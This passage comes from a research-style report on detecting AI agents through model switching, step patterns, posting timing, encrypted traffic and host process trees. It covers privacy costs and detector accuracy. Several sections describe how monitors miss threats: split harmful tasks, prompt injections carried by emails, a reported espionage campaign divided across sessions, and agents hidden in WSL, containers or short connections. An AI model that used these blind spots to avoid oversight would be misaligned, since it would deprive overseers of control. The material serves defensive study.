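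I = (1/3) log₂ 3 + (2/3) log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.528 + 0.390 = 0.918 bits

A score of 0.918 bits is the highest possible when a third of the calls use A and the rest use B, and the order of the calls doesn't affect it. If a program assigned the models at random in the same proportions, the score would be about zero in a large sample but tend to be higher in a small one. With 12 calls, randomly assigning four to A gives an average of about 0.08 bits and has a 1 in 495 chance of matching the planning calls exactly. A score of 0.918 is therefore good evidence that some rule connects the steps to the models.

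A program that is not an agent can also follow such a rule. For example, in a program that handles a shop's email, a programmer might write a rule that sends complaints to model A, which drafts a reply, and all other messages to model B, which files them in a folder. On a morning with 4 complaints and 8 other messages, the counts and the mutual information are the same as the agent's.

| System | Share of consecutive calls that change model | Mutual information |
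|---|---|---|
| Agent that finishes planning before it executes | 9% | 0.918 bits |
| Agent that plans before every two execution calls | 64% | 0.918 bits |
| Email program that receives one complaint, then two other messages, and so on | 64% | 0.918 bits |
| Random choice in the same proportions, large sample | 44% | About 0 |
| Agent that uses a single model | 0% | 0 |

The second agent and the email program have identical scores, while the single-model agent scores zero on both measures. A threshold on either measure would flag the email program and miss the single-model agent.

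The result also depends on how finely the observer labels the steps. If each of the 12 calls had its own label, such as "read the payments file", the mutual information would be 0.918 bits even if the models were chosen at random, because each label would occur with only one model. The observer would need to fix a short list of step types beforehand.

*MTRouter* (2026) presents a router for tasks with many turns and calculates the lift of its model choices. Lift is the probability of a model given a particular tool, divided by that model's overall probability. In the example above, the lift of model A for planning is 3, which is the number in the brackets of the formula. Mutual information is the average of the logarithm of the lift over all calls.

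The researchers used lift to show that their router favoured certain models for certain tools, and measured how often it switched models after an error. On one set of difficult questions, it used GPT-OSS-120B mostly in the early turns and hardly at all later. The router is a separate program, so a switch after an error was not the agent's own decision, though it might look like one. Routers also serve chatbots, so even switching that adapts to events is not specific to agents.

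### How common switching is

Usage data show that many models are in use, but not how often a single task uses several. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's usage by late 2025, and they describe developers as increasingly favouring a mixture of models. That share is based on tokens per model, so it would be the same whether each customer used one model or ten. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) analysed 90 days of OpenRouter data with the same limitation, because the data contained only daily totals for each model.

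Industry accounts suggest that ordinary applications often combine models. *Architecting Cost-Aware LLM Workloads with Model Router in Microsoft Foundry* (syarlagadda, 2026) describes companies that use cheap models for classification and light chat and stronger ones for harder requests. The post promotes Microsoft's router, so it is better evidence that companies do this than of how many do.

People also switch between models. In a survey for *LLMartini* (2025), 93% of respondents said they used two or more models concurrently. The survey was for a tool that compares and combines models, so its respondents may not be typical. Still, a person who pastes the same question into two chatbots calls two models within a minute without any automation.

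No published study appears to have tested whether model switching distinguishes agents from other software. Its true and false positive rates are therefore unknown, and any weight a detector gives it is a guess. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 sessions involve an agent. If switching occurred in 40% of the agent sessions and 30% of the others, a detector that flagged every switch would flag 40 agent sessions and 270 others. Its precision would be about 13%, only slightly above the base rate of 10%.

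A proper test would compare agents with ordinary applications that also use several models, with each labelled in advance. Gateways are well placed to run this test because both kinds of traffic pass through them, but their customers would still need to say which calls came from agents. The test might also show that switching has a narrower use. For example, a regular change from Opus to Sonnet after planning could help an observer recognise a Claude Code session that uses opusplan, though it would not show whether anyone was supervising the work.

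## How can a long task broken into steps be recognised?

An agent that uses one model from start to finish still leaves a sequence of steps. The order of the steps, the gaps between them and the moments when a person intervenes can help an observer recognise a long task. But length can mean more than one thing, and a detector that measures the wrong kind of length will miss many agents and flag many scheduled jobs.

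### Three kinds of length

A time horizon, such as METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, measures a task by the time a skilled person would need. Someone who knows the work has to estimate that time, because a log doesn't record it. Elapsed time can be calculated from two timestamps, and steps can be counted from a record of actions. The invented cases below show how far the three measures can diverge.

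| Activity | Time a skilled person would need | Elapsed time | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent traces a fault through an unfamiliar program | 5 hours | 20 minutes | 60 |
| Agent emails a supplier, waits for a reply and books a delivery | 15 minutes | 3 days | 5 |
| Scheduled job copies a folder every night | 5 minutes a night | 30 days | 2 a night |

The fault-finding session is short because a model reads in seconds what a person would read in half an hour. Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode (one complete attempt at a task) from a session (a continuous period of interaction). By these definitions, the month of copying is thirty episodes of one short task. A single episode of a long task can span several sessions if the system saves its state.

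An observer who treats every session as one task will therefore split some long tasks and combine some short ones. Longer records don't solve the problem. Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions, so a week of one user's activity probably mixes many tasks.

The longest chain of dependent steps is a better guide to a task's horizon than the total number of actions. An agent that resizes 40 images takes 40 actions, but its longest chain is one step because no action depends on another. An agent looking for the setting that slows down a website may test only eight settings, but if it chooses each one based on the last result, the chain is eight steps long.

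### Signs of decomposition

Agents often write a plan or task list before they act. Later subgoals depend on earlier results, and an agent may save notes so that it can resume after an interruption. If a step fails, the agent may change its approach.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes a run that shows all four signs. The experiment gave agents a memory and a way to message an operator, but no task. Each run had ten cycles, and the harness passed the agent's closing note from one cycle to the next. In this run, an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model began with an outline on the behaviour of ant colonies. While studying how ant-inspired algorithms fail, it thought of a new one, and over the next cycles it wrote the algorithm out, analysed it mathematically and programmed a simulation. In the last cycle it reviewed its code, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

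Seven of the 18 runs turned into projects of this kind. Breaking a task into steps therefore doesn't prove that somebody assigned the goal. The harness also encouraged some of what the agents did, since it supplied the memory and included a request for notes.

Ordinary software can show each of the same signs.

| Sign | Ordinary software that shows it | What would favour an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plan or task list | Build tool with a list of parts to compile | Items that appear, change or vanish as results come in |
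| Subgoals that depend on earlier results | Data pipeline in which each stage feeds the next | A step that nobody could have specified before the earlier result |
| Saved state and resumption | Large download that restarts where it broke off | Notes about what the program has learnt and should try next |
| Changed approach after failure | Installer that tries a second server | Changes that suit the particular error, over many different errors |

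Most of the signs in the right-hand column can be checked only with the text of the steps. Szeider ran no ordinary programs for comparison, so the experiment can't show how often a detector based on these signs would be wrong.

### How often a person steps in

Two measures describe how much an agent does between human inputs. Actions per human message is the number of tool calls divided by the number of messages the person sends. Time between human inputs is the gap from one message, approval or interruption to the next.

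Suppose a developer sends messages at 0, 10 and 50 minutes, and the agent makes 48 tool calls in the hour. The agent averages 16 actions per message, and the gaps between messages are 10 and 40 minutes. If the developer also approved each call with a click, there were 51 human inputs, and the agent averaged less than one action per input. The clicks go to the harness, so an observer who has only the conversation may not know about the approvals.

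Approvals are also becoming less informative. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans now start in a mode that screens actions without asking for approval each time. If a current log shows no approvals, that may mean only that the user kept the default setting.

In its 2026 usage study, Anthropic used turn length to measure how long Claude Code worked on its own. The 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product mattered as well as the models' ability.

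Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and subagents working in parallel shorten the turn further. One setting for Claude Opus 4.6 produced text 2.5 times as fast as normal. So an agent could become more independent while its turns got shorter.

Human involvement was also less common on harder tasks. Among Anthropic's wider customers, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, against 67% on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches. A message in the middle of a long task may therefore be a reply to the agent's question and not a sign that the person was watching.

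Some of these findings are easier to check than others. Turn lengths come directly from timestamps, but the figures for complexity and human involvement depend on labels that Claude assigned. Privacy rules kept staff from reading customers' data, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could.

Szeider's experiment shows how misleading a ratio of actions to messages can be. The operators replied only when an agent wrote to them, and said little. On average, the o3 agents used their memory 20.3 times per run and sent 0.7 messages, or about 29 memory operations per message. Claude Sonnet 4 used its memory 30.7 times and sent 8.3 messages, or about 3.7 operations per message. The ratios differ by a factor of almost eight, although no person was directing the work in either case.

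### Regular and irregular timing

An observer who can't read any messages may still know when an account acts. The coefficient of variation measures how irregular that timing is. It is the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean, so a process that runs every minute and one that runs every day can have the same value.

Intervals of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes have a mean of 30 minutes and a sample standard deviation of about 0.82, so their coefficient of variation is about 0.03. Intervals of 2, 55, 7 and 240 minutes have a mean of 76 minutes and a standard deviation of about 112, so their coefficient is about 1.47.

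The regular series could come from an agent that wakes every half hour or from a scheduled job that checks for new email, and the coefficient would be 0.03 for both. Agents also do this kind of work. The groups of tool calls that Anthropic rated highest for autonomy included routine checks on the health of computer systems, which simple scripts have done for decades.

An agent can post at irregular intervals without human intervention. Suppose it wakes every four hours and decides independently each time whether to post, with probability p. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1−p)/p, so the coefficient of variation is √(1−p). This is 0.5 for an agent that posts at three-quarters of its wake-ups and 0.71 for one that posts at half of them, and it approaches 1 as posts become rarer. If the agent instead writes three posts a minute apart at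 every wake-up, the intervals repeat as 1, 1 and 238 minutes, and the coefficient is about 1.40.

### What posting times showed on Moltbook

Researchers have tried this measure on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be claiming consciousness and founding a religion. Most ran on OpenClaw, a free agent framework with a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at set intervals to visit the site. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that agents would post at regular intervals unless a person told them to post.

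Li collected 226,938 posts from the first fourteen days. The coefficient excludes comments because agents often comment in reaction to others. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had written the five posts the method required.

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of classified agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Influenced by a person | 54.8% |

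Li then traced six themes that had drawn press attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three, including the claims of consciousness and the religion, started with accounts that posted irregularly. The conclusion that people were responsible for these themes depends heavily on whether the timing labels are right.

Li had no known cases to test the labels against. Li compared them with promotional language in the posts and with features of the owners' accounts on the social network X, but neither was associated with timing. Li took this to mean that the signals measure different things, but poor timing labels would explain the result equally well.

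A security breach created a natural experiment by closing the site for about 44 hours, and the operators cancelled every agent's login credentials. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 87.7% had irregular timing, against 36.9% overall, and Li concluded that agents run by people returned first. Elsewhere in the study, Li reports that the autonomous share rose from 9.2% just before the closure to 47.9% just after it, and explains that agents on a heartbeat resumed before people did. These two explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed new credentials from its owner, the order of return may show only which owners noticed first.

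How long agents are observed also affects the result. When Li extended the period from ten days to fourteen, agents that had looked regular turned out not to be, which lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points. Some of the 47.9% may therefore come from judging agents on only a few days of posts.

In *Form Without Function*, a larger study of the same site, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) interpreted irregular timing the opposite way, as a sign of automation, because the agents acted in rapid bursts with pauses between them. They examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting or commenting near the end of a 40-day period, and 99 of them exceeded the study's irregularity threshold of 0.7. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds.

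The speed of the actions, rather than their irregularity, is strong evidence of automation, because no person types that fast. Zerhoudi and colleagues add that such gaps fit scripts better than agents that read a post and consider a reply. The studies also used different data. Li used only posts, from thousands of agents, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and chose the most active accounts. Both could be right about some of the agents they studied, but together they show that a high coefficient does not always mean the same thing.

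Even a correct label would identify only who triggered a post. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent may post on an exact schedule for weeks while promoting whatever its owner told it to promote on the first day.

### When only the sequence shows the goal

Splitting a task into steps can hide its purpose, even unintentionally. An employee might ask an agent for a list of the company's customers, then for the date each contract ends, then for the price each customer pays. These requests could all be the start of an ordinary sales review. If the employee next asks the agent to send the combined table to a private email address, the sequence suggests that someone is taking the customer list. A filter that judges each request separately has much less evidence of this.

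A sequential monitor, usually another language model, rates the accumulated history again after each message. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of the different consequences of its two kinds of error. If the monitor misses a dangerous history, the system may help to cause harm, and if it flags a harmless one, a legitimate user loses a useful answer.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones, all split into smaller requests. The harmful tasks had three to thirteen requests each. They measured each monitor's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen harmful task a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

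A monitor given only the agent's current message reached an AUC of 0.904, and one given the whole history reached 0.960. With false positives limited to 10%, the first caught 78.4% of the harmful tasks and the second caught 95.6%. The history helped, but even without it, the purpose of a task was not completely hidden.

The monitors were much worse at recognising when a task became harmful. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. The full-history monitor raised its first flag inside that stretch in only 16.6% of harmful tasks. The best monitor, which first extracted suspicious passages and then rated them, did so in 49.5%. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. In the customer list example, this would mean stopping the employee while the sales review and the theft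 still look the same. Some flags were only slightly early, and a grace period of four messages raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points.

Reading more history didn't help against every threat. The full-history monitor scored 0.521, barely better than guessing, on prompt injections, where the harmful instruction reaches the agent through something it reads, such as an email. When the researchers told the monitor to judge the agent's actions rather than the content of the whole conversation, it scored 0.985 on prompt injections, and its score on the split tasks fell by only 0.008.

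The team also made versions of the harmful tasks in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. Monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these versions on most models.

All of these tasks are synthetic. One model, Gemma 4, wrote both the agents' replies and the results of their tools. Claude Opus 5 marked where the harm began in the split tasks, and in a check of 40 cases two different models chose exactly the same message 67.5% of the time. Half of the split tasks were harmful, a far higher share than in normal use. If one task in 1,000 were harmful, a batch of 100,000 would contain 100 harmful tasks. A monitor that matched the full-history results would flag about 96 of them along with 9,990 harmless tasks, so roughly one flag in a hundred would be correct.

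### Evidence spread across sessions

A monitor that reads one conversation can't see a task that someone has split across several conversations. In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. According to the summary in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a separate program coordinated the operation and handed out small tasks that looked innocent, and Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from different agent sessions.

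Some security researchers doubted the account when it appeared, because Anthropic published no technical details, such as network addresses, that others could use to check it. The case is a plausible example of a purpose that became visible only when the records were combined. It can't show how well the method works in general, because outsiders don't know how many harmless customers the same search would have flagged or how many campaigns it missed.

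Brown and colleagues built a monitor that makes such connections while the activity is still going on.

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
3. If a request looks suspicious enough, or a group accumulates enough moderately suspicious requests, the system passes the most relevant ones to a language model.
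4. That model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the new request.

The team split each simulated cyberattack among several accounts and hid the pieces in a stream of harmless conversations with coding agents and web assistants. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
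|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The monitor that worked across accounts did better than the ordinary monitor at both levels of background traffic, but it caught fewer attacks when harmless conversations were more common. To catch 85% of attacks in the larger stream, it had to refuse something in 4.30% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary monitor would have had to do so in 9.01%. One such stream contained 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so even a rate of 1.47% would mean refusals in about 400 harmless conversations. Real traffic would probably contain a far smaller share of attacks.

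Brown and colleagues say that their monitor helps with divided attacks but doesn't solve the problem. The pieces of a task must be similar enough for the monitor to place them in related groups. *Magnet* (2026) argues that providers should instead connect sessions by tracking what a user has gradually become able to do with the system's help, and judge this separately from what the user seems to intend. This could reveal a task whose pieces have little in common, but providers would have to keep records about each user for a long time.

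## What can the network and the host computer reveal?

The monitors in the previous section read what agents write. A network operator usually can't, because agents communicate over encrypted connections, and a company may prefer not to read its employees' conversations. Traffic patterns and the host computer's records can still reveal something.

### What encryption leaves visible

When a program calls a model over the internet, encryption hides the prompt and the reply. Anyone on the network path between them can still see each packet's size and direction, the time it passed, and the addresses at both ends. They can often see the name of the service too. A computer normally finds the service's address through a DNS query, a lookup in the internet's directory of names, and then sends the name again when it starts the connection. A newer standard called Encrypted Client Hello hides the name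 in that second step, but Canale and Soulis note that the DNS query or the address may still reveal the service.

Language models leak more than most services because providers stream replies piece by piece. If each piece travels in its own packet, packet sizes track word lengths. Canale and Soulis cite an attack that used packet sizes to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' replies and infer the topic of 53%. Major providers now group the pieces and pad them to standard sizes, which hides the individual words but not the timing of the exchange.

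An agent's rhythm is distinctive because it alternates between the model and its tools. Suppose the coding agent from the first section is fixing its failing test on a laptop. An observer on the network would see roughly this:

1. Several packets leave for the model provider as the harness sends the prompt.
2. After a short pause, a stream of packets comes back with the model's reply.
3. The traffic stops while the laptop runs the test. If the tool needs the internet, for example to download a missing library, traffic to a different address fills the gap.
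4. A larger group of packets leaves for the provider, because the prompt has grown.

Researchers call a run of consecutive packets in one direction a burst. A series of growing outgoing bursts, each followed by a reply and a gap, fits an agent well. It also fits a person chatting through a program that resends the whole conversation with each message. In that case, the gaps are the time the person takes to read and type.

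*ANT* (2026), a dataset of agent traffic, treats a call to the model, the use of a tool and the analysis of its result as one basic unit of behaviour. The project also tested whether traffic can reveal when an agent is doing something harmful. All 13 methods it compared were more than 90% accurate, but seven recognised fewer than half of the malicious cases. High accuracy means little when malicious cases are rare. If 5% of cases were malicious, a method that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate.

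### Which agent is it?

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system meant to identify individual agents from encrypted traffic. The agents were GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share. Some can search the web, run code or call other companies' services. These tools run on OpenAI's side, so an observer near the user sees only the traffic from the conversation with ChatGPT and from whatever the browser loads along with it.

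Tool use still affected the traffic. When a GPT generated an image, a short text came first, then a wait, then a large burst of data. A literature search began with a quick call and continued with a long stretch of text. Traffic from conversations without tools looked fairly uniform.

The team chose 50 of the most popular GPTs, which accounted for about two-thirds of visits to the top 500. They wrote 150 prompts for each and sent them with a scripted browser. After discarding unsuitable conversations, including text-only ones shorter than 500 characters, they had 7,311 recordings. They also made 428 recordings of 166 other GPTs.

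AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time slices and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction in each slice, which gives 7,200 numbers. A convolutional neural network, a type of classifier that is good at finding local patterns, then uses these numbers to identify the GPT.

Zhang and colleagues measured success with the F1 score. If P is precision and R is the true positive rate, also called recall, then

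F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They calculated the score for each GPT and took the average.

| Traffic the observer can see | Only the 50 chosen GPTs | Other GPTs as well |
|---|---|---|
| Everything during the conversation | 0.866 | 0.848 |
| Only the exchange with ChatGPT | 0.824 | 0.812 |

The score fell when the observer could see less traffic and, slightly, when other GPTs were present. Some of the extra traffic in the upper row came from the scripted browser following links in the replies, which it did half of the time. AgentPrint also confused GPTs with one another when they mostly produced plain text. The team had excluded GPTs that used no special capabilities, so the average would probably be lower for a random selection of GPTs.

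The classifier also distinguished five kinds of behaviour, such as image generation and calls to outside services. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.924 for this in their main text and 0.889 in an appendix. In all these tests, they assumed that the observer could isolate a conversation from the user's other browsing and that the user was talking to one agent at a time.

The tests with other GPTs come closest to testing unseen agents. Zhang and colleagues describe these GPTs as previously unseen, but also say they randomly divided each agent's recordings between training and testing. It is therefore unclear whether the classifier had trained on other conversations with the same GPTs. The classifier only had to label each of these GPTs as "none of the 50".

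AgentPrint recorded only conversations with GPTs. Its score of 0.866 therefore measures how well the method can identify which agent is running when the observer already knows that one is, not how well it can distinguish agents from ordinary automation such as backups, crawlers or package installers.

### Which model, and what is the team doing?

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) examined traffic from individual models and from teams of agents. For the individual models, the researchers sent 60 prompts to each of ten models 100 times, producing 60,000 conversations. The study is about cloud services, but the researchers downloaded the models and ran them on their own server, so the recordings contain little of the variation in delay that a busy commercial service would add.

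A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, identified the model with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rates for the ten models, and guessing would give 10%. In a more detailed analysis, burst features alone gave 94.2%, while the total volume and direction of traffic gave only 30.2%.

Models produce text at different speeds and word their answers differently, and both affect the bursts. But the classifier may also have relied on a more superficial clue, the size of the smallest burst in a reply. This size hardly varied for any given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues think fixed records added by the server could explain this. If such a record contained the model's name, for example, the classifier would partly be measuring the name's length, and a provider could remove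 the clue by changing the record.

In a separate test, accuracy fell from 93.2% to 69.5% with instructions added around the prompts, and to between 75.0% and 88.8% with different temperatures. Increasing the number of candidate models from five to twenty lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 92.2%. All of the prompts fit in a single packet, but an agent's prompt may contain hours of history, so the results may not hold for agents.

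The second part of the benchmark used teams of two to five agents, arranged in either a star or a network, with every agent using the same small model. The teams worked on ten categories of task, including bug fixing, bargaining and contract analysis. The observer had to name the category of task and could see traffic between the agents and the model, but not the messages between agents. Pouryousef and colleagues report 2,838 runs in their summary but 3,970 usable recordings in their description of the method.

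| Traffic the observer can see | Star | Network |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 78.0% | 66.5% |
| Up to four agents | 85.9% | 84.3% |

With ten categories, guessing would again give 10%, so one agent's traffic revealed a good deal about what the whole team was doing. But accuracy fell from 83.0% to 52.0% when the classifier was trained on teams organised as stars and tested on teams organised as networks, or the reverse. An observer trying to recognise an unfamiliar swarm would probably have no training examples of its arrangement.

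The benchmark also doesn't test the hardest part of detecting orchestration, which is deciding whether several connections belong together. Each recording contained only one team's traffic, already separated from everything else. The classifier was not used to distinguish a star from a network or a team from a single agent.

Neither AgentPrint nor the benchmark included ordinary automation, so neither study can show how often a traffic classifier would mistake ordinary software for an agent. The benchmark's main test used new prompts, but only models that had appeared in the classifier's training data.

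### What the host records

An operating system keeps track of which program started which, in a structure called a process tree. In the failing-test example, the terminal starts the coding agent, the agent starts a shell (a program that runs typed commands), and the shell starts the test. A detector can therefore use the tree to trace a harmless-looking program back to the agent. Canale and Soulis discovered this by accident when their detector attributed one of their test programs to the AI coding agent they had used to run the experiment. They had to separate the two before they could continue.

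The system also lists which process is connected to which address. But an address may not identify a service, because many unrelated services share the addresses of content-delivery networks, companies that carry other companies' traffic. Windows briefly caches the answers to recent DNS queries, so a detector can check which name led to an address. This check is unnecessary for a few providers, such as Anthropic, which publishes a range of addresses that only its model service uses.

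Canale and Soulis divide the agent software on company computers into nine classes:

- coding agents that run in a terminal
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- AI assistants inside other editors
- programs that run models locally
- browsers with agents
- frameworks for building agents
- homemade agents
- supporting software such as tool servers and gateways

They also distinguish six layers of evidence. The table compares what Claude Code and a short homemade Python agent left on the same laptop.

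| Layer | Claude Code | Homemade agent |
|---|---|---|
| Software identity | A recognisable program in a known location | Only the name of Python |
| Running processes | Starts shells | Starts a shell |
| Network | Connects to Anthropic's addresses | Connects to Anthropic's addresses |
| Installation | Editor extension, software package and launcher | Nothing |
| Configuration | Folders in the user's profile | Nothing |
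| History | Recent activity in a project folder | Nothing |

Without its connection or its shell, the homemade agent would look like any other Python script.

Their detector, Agent Detector, scans a Windows computer once an hour for all six layers. Its catalogue lists 39 tools and has 184 entries for model services and related sites. It ignores connections from web browsers and never reads prompts or the contents of files. If it finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user a notice to acknowledge but doesn't block anything.

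### The model-contact-then-shell rule

The detector relies mainly on one rule for agents not in any catalogue. It flags a process that is connected to a model service and has a shell, or a similar program that runs commands, among its children or grandchildren. The connection suggests the process uses a model, and the shell suggests it can act on the computer.

An hourly scan records the connection and the shell at one moment, so it doesn't show which came first. Canale and Soulis suggest a stricter version for systems that log events continuously, which would flag a process that looks up a model service and then starts a shell. This would catch agents that finish between scans, but Canale and Soulis didn't test it.

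They did test the hourly version, along with two rules that ignore which service the process is connected to. They used 12 synthetic agents and nine ordinary workloads. The agents contacted real services with an invalid key and sent harmless commands to a shell, so no model chose their actions. Three of the ordinary workloads were behavioural twins, which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted services unrelated to AI. Five were common programming jobs, such as installing packages or compiling a program, and the last was a script with an unused AI setting. Each count below is based on the majority result of five runs with a standard user's permissions.

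| Detector | Agents detected | Ordinary workloads flagged |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

The two behavioural rules flagged all three twins and npm install, which programmers run many times a day to install JavaScript packages. On one researcher's laptop, the broader rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer, the program behind the Windows desktop. Both programs can hold encrypted connections and start shells.

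Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and with administrator rights it found 11 of the 12. Canale and Soulis had also corrected it after earlier versions failed on five of these cases, so those five are no longer a fair test. Zero false positives among nine workloads is weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. Even if the nine were a random sample of ordinary software, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 0% to about 34%.

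The detector also reported three AI components, including a script that called a model but had no tools. Canale and Soulis counted these separately because they are not agents, though a company might still want to know about them.

Requiring a connection to a model service excludes the ordinary package installer and Windows Explorer, but not ordinary programs that use a model. For example, a script might ask a model to summarise the day's code changes and then run a fixed command to publish the summary. This script would satisfy even the stricter version of the rule, although a programmer chose both steps in advance. A code editor that completes lines with AI could also satisfy it when the user opens a terminal, depending on which of the editor's processes makes the connection. The test set contained no fixed workflow that called a model and then ran a command.

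Shared addresses could cause further mistakes. If one program has recently looked up a model service, the detector treats any program's connection to that address as a connection to the service. A package installer that contacts a different service at the same address could then satisfy the rule. None of the nine workloads satisfied it this way, but Canale and Soulis warn that few of them used the same content-delivery networks as the model services.

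The rule can also miss real agents, because an agent that edits files from within its own process or controls a browser directly may never start a shell. The detector found the browser agent in the test only because that agent was connected to Anthropic's reserved addresses.

### What the detector couldn't see

In the tests, the detector scanned most agents within seconds of their start, when the relevant DNS answers were still in the computer's cache. To see how long this advantage lasts, Canale and Soulis ran 12 agents that each kept one connection open for six minutes to a service with a shared address. After 295 seconds, all 12 connections were still open, but the detector could no longer identify the service behind any of them. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent.

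An agent that connects to its model only in short bursts is also easy to miss. One synthetic agent called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. The detector found it in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random moments, even though the agent was working the whole time.

The detector missed three other agents completely. One ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. Another reached its model through an intermediary that was not in the catalogue. The third ran inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which keeps its programs in a separate virtual machine. The detector also misses agents that run in containers, other virtual machines or the cloud. Continuous logging would help with the first case but not with programs that are not visible from the host.

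The detector can also be misleading about tools it recognises. When run with administrator rights, it reported background services of Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex app as active, but these services run whether or not anyone is using the apps. With an earlier version of its catalogue, it reported the remains of a GitHub Copilot tool that was not installed, because VS Code had started using the same folder. The catalogue needs regular updates, like an antivirus program's list of known viruses.

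### What each position can measure, and the cost to privacy

The host is a better place than the network to measure orchestration, because a network operator has to guess which connections belong to the same task. If each worker is a separate process, the host's records show the largest number of workers running at once and any parent process they share. Workers that share one process are harder to count.

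The host's records don't show a model switch behind an aggregator, but Pouryousef and colleagues' results suggest that network traffic patterns might reveal it. Nobody has demonstrated this for the calls within one agent's task, and ordinary applications switch models too.

Continuous logging on the host can record the order and timing of the commands in a long task, while an hourly scan can only show that an agent was present at certain times. An observer on the network can estimate the length of the task, and perhaps the number of steps, from the cycle of requests, replies and gaps. Neither host nor network monitoring shows whether a person is supervising the agent, unless it also records approvals or other input.

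These measurements can also reveal a lot about the people who use agents. Pouryousef and colleagues used only the traffic of the reply to identify which of six types of prompt a user had sent. They were right in 67.4% of cases, compared with 16.7% for guessing. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could do this, and the user would have no way of noticing.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. They asked 49 people which agents they would use at work, then simulated AgentPrint's identification errors. The correct occupational group was among the method's top three guesses 69.1% of the time. That is only slightly better than naming the three most common groups for everyone, which would have been right for 33 of the 49 people, or 67%. The method did better on simulated workers in occupations where language models are most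 useful, with 73.9% against about 52% for the same strategy. The team also used a language model to assess 12,432 GPTs, and it classified 110 as ones whose use would directly reveal something about the user's health.

Monitoring on the host mainly affects the privacy of employees. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to collect as little as possible, but they acknowledge that its hourly reports add up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. They advise organisations covered by European data protection law to assume they need a formal impact assessment. In France, companies with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing this kind of monitoring. Continuous logs would reveal the most about orchestration and long tasks, but they are more intrusive than the hourly scans because they can record every command that runs on an employee's computer,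 whether an agent or the employee started it.

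## Can a website or server tell an agent from a person or a script?

Without access to a visitor's computer or network, a website can use only the requests it receives and, if its pages contain a recording script, what the visitor does on them. Some agents identify themselves by signing their requests, but this is voluntary, so the website has to recognise others by their behaviour. It can do this passively, by recording how a visitor moves the mouse, types, scrolls and pauses, or actively, by adding something to the page or server that a language model may act on and an ordinary script will not.

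### Mouse, keyboard and scrolling

A browser reports mouse and keyboard events to the page it displays. When a person moves the mouse to a button and clicks, the page receives a stream of pointer positions, then one event as the mouse button goes down and another as it comes up. Pressing and releasing a key also produces two events. A script that records these events can calculate how long a key stays down, how much time passes between keys and how much the pointer's path curves.

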